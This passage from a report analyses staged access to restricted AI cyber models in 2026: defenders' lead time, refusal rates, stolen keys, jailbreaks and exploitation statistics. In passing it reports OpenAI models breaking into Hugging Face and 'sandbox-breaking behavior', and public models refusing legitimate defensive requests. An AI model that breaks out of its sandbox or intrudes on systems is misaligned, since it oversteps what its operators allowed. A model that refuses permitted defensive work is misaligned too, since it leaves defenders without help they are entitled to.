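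### Late access uses up the lead

Delays of that length were common in 2026. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview four to seven months after its announcement, defenders' lead over attackers would have ended between 7 August and 7 November. The next table shows how much of that lead remained when each group of defenders could first use a Mythos model.

| Defenders | First access | Days left, 4-month lead | Days left, 7-month lead |
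|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 122 | 214 |
| Second Glasswing group | 2 June at the earliest | 66 | 158 |
| Business customers, through Claude Security | 21 August | none | 78 |
| Approved applicants, including individuals | 6 October at the earliest | none | 32 |

The last two groups started with Mythos 5 or 5.1, which are newer than Mythos Preview, so they may still have had a lead in finding flaws that only those models can find. Each new restricted model creates another such lead. But an organisation that always gets access six months after the first partners will have little or no lead each time, however often the developers improve their models.

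GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, 143 days after the Glasswing announcement. By then, the restricted models had lost some of their advantage. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, though the top scores on that test were already close to the maximum. GLM-5.3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, but Epoch AI's later Firefox experiment showed that it could build working exploits.

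With early access, Mozilla shipped fixes for the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found in the same month that Anthropic announced Glasswing. Results for other partners are harder to judge. Anthropic reported in May that partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws but did not say how many they had fixed in total. Open-source maintainers, most of whom received reports rather than access to the model, were much slower. By 2 November, almost seven months after the announcement, Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the flaws it had reported to them.

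When Anthropic launched a wider programme of help for infrastructure and open-source software in October, it acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). The head start from staged access had let defenders find many flaws, but it was too short for open-source maintainers to fix most of those reported to them.

The dates in the table are based on the assumption that attackers can use a new open-weight model as soon as it appears. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that attackers still lacked the skill to expand their operations with AI as much as they wanted to. If he is right, defenders have somewhat longer than the benchmark comparisons suggest. However, their head start does not protect them against flaws that older, public models can already find.

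### Large firms first

Axios reports that some organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity. Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which others could use its best model to search their software for vulnerabilities. Its first partners included some of the world's richest technology firms, which already had large security teams.

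Anthropic argues that these firms can protect the most people. A repair to Windows helps every customer who installs it, including a dental practice with no access to Mythos. When there are only 50 places, this is a good reason to choose software makers. It is a weaker reason to choose a bank or a power company, because they mostly fix their own systems and their competitors remain exposed.

The reasoning also doesn't help a small maintainer whose code few people would consider important until someone attacked it. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 do, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners in June made up about 0.1% of that total.

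Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations under Glasswing and scanned many projects itself, but scans add to maintainers' work. Maintainers with access to the model could also use it to check reports, draft fixes or look for variants. Since October, individual maintainers with an ordinary paid subscription have been able to apply for Defense Access. This removes much of the formal barrier, but it came six months late and maintainers have to pay for the subscription themselves.

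Defenders outside the United States have had less certain access. The second Glasswing group included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before the October change, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Attackers can choose targets in any country, and much of the same software runs everywhere, so excluding foreign defenders leaves gaps that affect Americans too.

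### Defenders whom the safeguards block

Defenders without special access have to use public models, which often refuse to help them. Many faced high refusal rates in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face investigated with the open-weight GLM-5.2 because American models' safeguards had blocked its requests.

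OpenAI's own test shows how much depends on the level of access. It measures how often a model completes advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

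The test shows that removing the outer filters has almost no effect on requests that OpenAI considers high-risk, because Sol's training makes it refuse them anyway. A defender who wants to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous will usually need Daybreak Red. The test consists of high-risk requests, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how Daybreak Blue handles ordinary defensive work.

Safeguards are becoming less disruptive. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The new safeguards are just as robust, according to Anthropic. Fable 5.2 still blocks test attacks and exploit building, and passes such requests to the older Opus 4.8.

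Vetting can take more than two weeks, so a defender who applies for Red Team Access during a break-in may not get an answer until the attackers are gone. Hospitals and other likely targets would do better to apply before they need access, but organisations with few security staff are the least likely to plan ahead.

### Rival models and stolen access

Restricting one model achieves little if attackers can get the same results from another. Sceptics made this point when Aisle reproduced some of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheaper models. Some evidence suggests that other models cannot fully match the newest one. Pogorelec reports that a security firm, which Anthropic does not name, found that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the bugs that Mythos found and the firm confirmed. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla says each round of searching with Claude has left fewer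 and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1.

If the firm's figure is typical, at least one rival could have found each of the other five in six vulnerabilities. The restriction can still be useful, because some of those rivals may also have had safeguards or restricted access. But the restricted model's total number of findings greatly overstates how many vulnerabilities only it can find.

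The restriction can also fail if attackers obtain a trusted user's access. Axios reported in June that criminals sell one another stolen API keys and jailbreak prompts. If each organisation with access had a 0.5% chance a year of losing control of it, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. At that rate, opening access to thousands of defenders would make some misuse very likely.

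Because access can be stolen, developers have reason to limit the damage from each theft. A key that expires within seven days is less useful to a thief, and someone who steals a Claude Security customer's account cannot use it to request an exploit directly from Mythos. Developers can also close an account when they notice misuse, which they cannot do with an open-weight model.

A trusted user's model may also act outside its instructions. OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misaligned models as well as from malicious people. It advises customers to keep these models off the open internet and away from sensitive systems when running them. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set.

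### Governments and the timetable

Governments have influenced who gets access and when. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

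The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that withdrew models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every developer. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

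The dispute was still unresolved ten days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Customers could use Mythos 5 again by 21 August, when Anthropic added it to Claude Security. The order did not affect Mythos Preview, so the first Glasswing partners could keep using it. But any defender who had planned to rely on Mythos 5 lost some lead time, while OpenAI kept expanding access to its own cyber models.

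Anthropic and the US government have continued to cooperate during the dispute. They worked together on expanding Glasswing and now jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so officials have a say in who may test power grids and interbank payment systems with the least restricted version of Mythos. These reviews take longer than those for Red Team Access and have no target date.

None of these arrangements covers open-weight models. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them as their abilities approached those of closed models. A rule would have to take effect before a developer published the weights, and an American rule might not bind a Chinese company such as Zhipu. Rules for closed models can delay or limit access to each new one, but defenders still have to plan for when an open-weight model catches up.

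## What attackers have done with the new capability

Restricting access to models helps defenders only if attackers would otherwise use the models to do damage. Up to the summer of 2026, attackers exploited more flaws than in the year before, but the number of disclosed flaws grew much more. From September, authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States reported a rise in attacks or breaches. British and American officials linked many of the AI-assisted attacks to exposed credentials and careless settings, which attackers can use without finding a new flaw.

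### Disclosure, exploitation and harm

People who disagree about the danger often cite different counts:

- Flaws disclosed. CVE totals show how many flaws people have found and published.
- Flaws known to be exploited. VulnCheck and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) each keep a catalogue of flaws with evidence that attackers have used them.
- Harm done. This covers stolen records, interrupted services and lost money.

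One count can rise without the others. The flaw behind the Equifax breach exposed millions of people's records, but it is one entry in a catalogue, just like a flaw that attackers used against a single blog. A break-in with a stolen password doesn't add to either of the first two counts.

The number of break-ins that involve AI is closer to a measure of harm. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 saw AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. That percentage doesn't show how much damage the incidents did or whether they would have succeeded without AI. Investigators may also have missed AI use that left no traces.

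### Google's study of disclosure and exploitation

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosed flaws with those that attackers exploited. The researchers counted exploited flaws by month from January 2025 to August 2026 and separated zero-days from n-days. They also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest.

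Vulnerability disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Exploitation rose less steeply. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, The Record).

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
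|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| All | 10.5 | 18 |

N-days account for about 60% of the increase. Zero-days rose mainly because attackers exploited 22 in August. Without August, the monthly average for 2026 would be between 9 and 10, only slightly above the 2025 figure. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI tools analyse patches and published demonstrations than to search for zero-days. This explanation fits the laboratory results on turning fixes into exploits, but the counts alone can't show which attackers used AI.

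Half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker remotely run code on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of these probable AI discoveries as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. That leaves about 3% of each group rated above medium.

Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers point AI at important systems instead of scanning software in general, so they find more flaws that matter. Public records also don't show AI's role in many discoveries, because finders don't have to say what tools they used.

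### Three catalogues with the same pattern

VulnCheck and CISA also recorded slower growth in exploitation than in disclosure. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a review by Cisco's security researchers, reports the change in CISA's catalogue.

| Source | Period | Rise in exploited flaws | Rise in disclosed flaws |
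|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August 2026 | about two thirds, compared with the 2025 monthly average | double, from January to August |
| VulnCheck | January to June 2026 | 10%, compared with the previous six months | 45% |
| CISA | To the end of September 2026 | 37%, compared with a year earlier | 105% |

The increases differ in size partly because the organisations count different things. A third of VulnCheck's entries concern software for managing websites, including many WordPress add-ons. CISA is more selective. It had listed only 12 of 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit on its decoy machines.

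CISA's catalogue grew by 37%, not far above the previous year's 30%. If attackers always exploited the same share of disclosed flaws, it would have grown by 105%, as disclosures did. Rosendahl concludes that this is not a "zero-day apocalypse", but he doesn't find the figures reassuring, because a third of the entries concern flaws from 2025 or earlier. Many organisations had evidently not installed the fixes.

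Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. The corresponding figures were 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of quick exploits barely changed while the number of new flaws grew rapidly. He cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later, so the count for 2026 will rise.

### How an average time to exploitation becomes negative

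Mandiant, which Google owns, measures time to exploitation from the release of a patch. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For each flaw, the calculation is:

time to exploitation = date of first known exploitation − date of patch

An attack on a zero-day comes before the patch, so its time is negative. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. They use seven of them before the patch, by 16 days on average, and three after it, by 14 days on average:

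(7 × −16 + 3 × 14) / 10 = −7 days

Some patches can therefore come in time even when the average is −7 days. In this example, installing patches within a few days protects against attacks on three of the ten flaws, and against later attacks on the other seven.

The average can also fall without any attacker becoming faster. If attackers used eight of the ten flaws before the patch and two after it, with the same delays, the average would fall to −10 days. Mandiant studied 138 flaws for 2023, and in a set of that size, a single zero-day that attackers had used for a year before the patch would lower the average by 2.6 days.

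Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in 2023 were zero-days and that the average time to exploitation was 5 days. Some of the exploitation dates are estimates, because victims often give only the month an attack began or don't disclose the date at all, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

Other organisations measure time to exploit from a different starting point or study different flaws. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* cites an analysis in which the average time to exploit, counted from public disclosure, is 44 days, down from 745 days six years ago. In that analysis, n-days (flaws that are already publicly known) made up more than 80% of the flaws exploited over four years.

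| Source | Period | Measured from | Time to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | 2025 | Release of the patch | −7 days, mean |
| Analysis cited by TechRadar | Latest year covered | Public disclosure | 44 days, mean |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 | Publication of the CVE | 80 days, median |

Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026, Townsend reports. The headline figure in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) also comes from Rapid7. VulnCheck's median is much longer, probably because its catalogue includes old flaws that attackers were late to exploit.

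In VulnCheck's data, the median time to exploitation fell in the first half of 2026, but the share of flaws that attackers had exploited by the day the CVE came out also fell, from 29% in 2025 to 23%. Attackers seem to have become faster mainly at exploiting publicly known flaws rather than zero-days. That agrees with Google's finding on n-days, and it makes slow patching more dangerous.

### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

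On 11 May 2026, Google disclosed the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group planned to use it against many victims, but that the group's own mistakes probably interfered. Google told the tool's developers, who released a patch.

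Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The exploit code contained a severity score that the model had invented, unusually detailed help menus and explanatory notes like those in programming lessons. These clues are better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw. But the type of flaw supports Google's conclusion that AI helped find it. The developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the program, and a model is better suited than a fuzzer to finding that kind of flaw, as it is to finding the clinic website's missing permission check.

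John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, thinks there are probably many more AI-built zero-days for each one investigators can trace. A careful attacker could remove the clues that exposed this hacking group. But Hultquist's estimate is a judgement rather than a count, and the one confirmed case seems to have done little damage.

Government hackers were also using models. Google saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and test exploits. A group with suspected links to China tried to get Google's Gemini model to look for flaws in router software. Google's account does not show how many successful attacks came from this research.

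In another case from 2026, attackers exploited a flaw that defenders had found with AI. A research agent from the company Hacktron AI discovered the flaw, which was serious, in BeyondTrust's software for remote access and support. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Some stole data and others installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The discovery was still worthwhile because it led to a fix, but attackers also learned from it where to look on machines whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

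### The rise since September 2026

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as late as 3 November, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

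The two statements are compatible, because many of the new attacks don't depend on a catalogued flaw. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen attackers using agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion. Developers had made these frameworks for authorised security tests, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

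The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers used, and thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks. The frameworks help attackers because they work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run on many targets at once. In minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They generate a lot of suspicious traffic, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

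Japan has the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure includes all unauthorised access, so it doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused.

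On 5 December, the FBI issued a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Since at least October, the FBI had seen AI-assisted campaigns around the world against government, law enforcement and several kinds of critical infrastructure. The attackers guessed passwords, looked for exposed login pages and combined several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system.

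According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools but gave no number. Neither the British nor the American warning therefore gives enough information to estimate how much harm the attacks did. Part of the increase may also reflect better recognition of these attacks, since Artex, one of the most common frameworks, often leaves its name in the traffic it sends.

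### Two of 442

Garrity's strongest evidence that the alarm is overstated is how few of the flaws Anthropic discovered have been exploited. He searched CVE records, security advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger for flaws credited to the company, then compared them with VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws. By 9 November he had found 442 CVEs, of which attackers had exploited two, or 0.45%. VulnCheck presents this as a sign that the discoveries have been of little use to attackers.

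The figure does support the narrower claim that publishing these flaws has not led to a wave of known attacks on them, and that a company should not patch a flaw first just because Claude found it. VulnCheck's data on AI-found flaws in general, of which 14 out of 1,061 (1.3%) were exploited, supports the same conclusion.

With only two cases, however, the true rate is uncertain. If each flaw had the same chance of exploitation, two cases in 442 would be compatible with a rate from about 0.05% to 1.6%. The upper end is slightly above the 1.4% that VulnCheck found for flaws in general, so the data don't firmly show that attackers exploit Anthropic's discoveries less often than other flaws.

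The 0.45% rate also doesn't measure how dangerous the flaws were when the model found them, because defenders usually fix a flaw before its CVE appears. In VulnCheck's first count, from April, 28 of the 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic were in Firefox, which updates itself on most users' computers. Attackers had little to gain from exploiting flaws that most users no longer had. The rate may therefore be low partly because defenders found these flaws before attackers did.

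Some of the 442 flaws, especially those in equipment that owners seldom update, could still join the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue, because detection can be slow. Half of the exploited flaws already there took more than 80 days to appear. Most of the 442 had probably been public for less than four months, since Garrity had counted 126 CVEs from Anthropic's findings by late July.

Government hackers try to keep their exploits secret, so their attacks may take even longer to appear. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's investigations, reports that spies typically spent 122 days inside a network in 2025 before anyone detected them (Kutscher, 2026). One hidden program stayed on network equipment for almost 400 days. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so investigators may never learn how such an intruder got in.

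Garrity's count of two also covers only the 442 flaws, which defenders found. It excludes cases where criminals use AI to find a different flaw or to exploit one that a person found. It would not include the May exploit or an intrusion with a guessed password. The count is good evidence about the consequences of Anthropic's published discoveries, but very little evidence about how much AI helps attackers in other ways.

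Garrity calls the effect of AI discovery "real but modest" and expects to learn more as capable models become widely available. His data ended too early to include most of the autumn attacks. Those attacks fit Murphy and Stone's prediction that AI would make neglected security more dangerous, and fit less well with the fear that attackers would mainly use AI to produce many zero-days.

### How attackers got in

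Exploits are the most common way into a network but account for only a minority of intrusions. Mandiant's figures for 2025 are a useful baseline because Kutscher did not consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches.

| Attack or set of attacks | How attackers got in or planned to |
|---|---|
| Criminals' exploit, May 2026 | A new flaw, probably found with AI |
| BeyondTrust, 2026 | A flaw that its finder had disclosed days earlier |
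| Campaigns described by the FBI, autumn 2026 | Guessed passwords, exposed credentials and careless settings |
| Mandiant's investigations, 2025 | Exploits in 32% of cases, deceptive phone calls in 11%, access from an earlier break-in in 10% and deceptive emails in 6% |

Faster patching would help most with flaws like BeyondTrust's. Moody's found that exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch, Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. If attackers begin on the fourth day after disclosure, an organisation that takes 87 days is exposed for 83. A CISA directive recommends patching within as little as three days when attackers are already using a flaw or could automate its use. Few organisations can patch every CVE that quickly, but the directive's conditions apply to far fewer flaws.

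Patching doesn't protect against a guessed password. The FBI advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and replace permanent software credentials with ones that expire quickly. It also recommends first fixing the weaknesses that lead to important systems, instead of going in order of severity, because automated attackers can combine several minor weaknesses. Since these attacks move faster than people can respond, the FBI wants systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically. The NCSC's David Chismon, however, considers fully autonomous defence too immature to rely on and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

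Defenders have to prepare differently for zero-days, because no patch exists yet. They can limit what an intruder can reach and keep logs for longer than 90 days. After attackers exploited a zero-day in Citrix's NetScaler networking equipment in September, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal told customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the fix. The patch might not remove an attacker who had already broken in.
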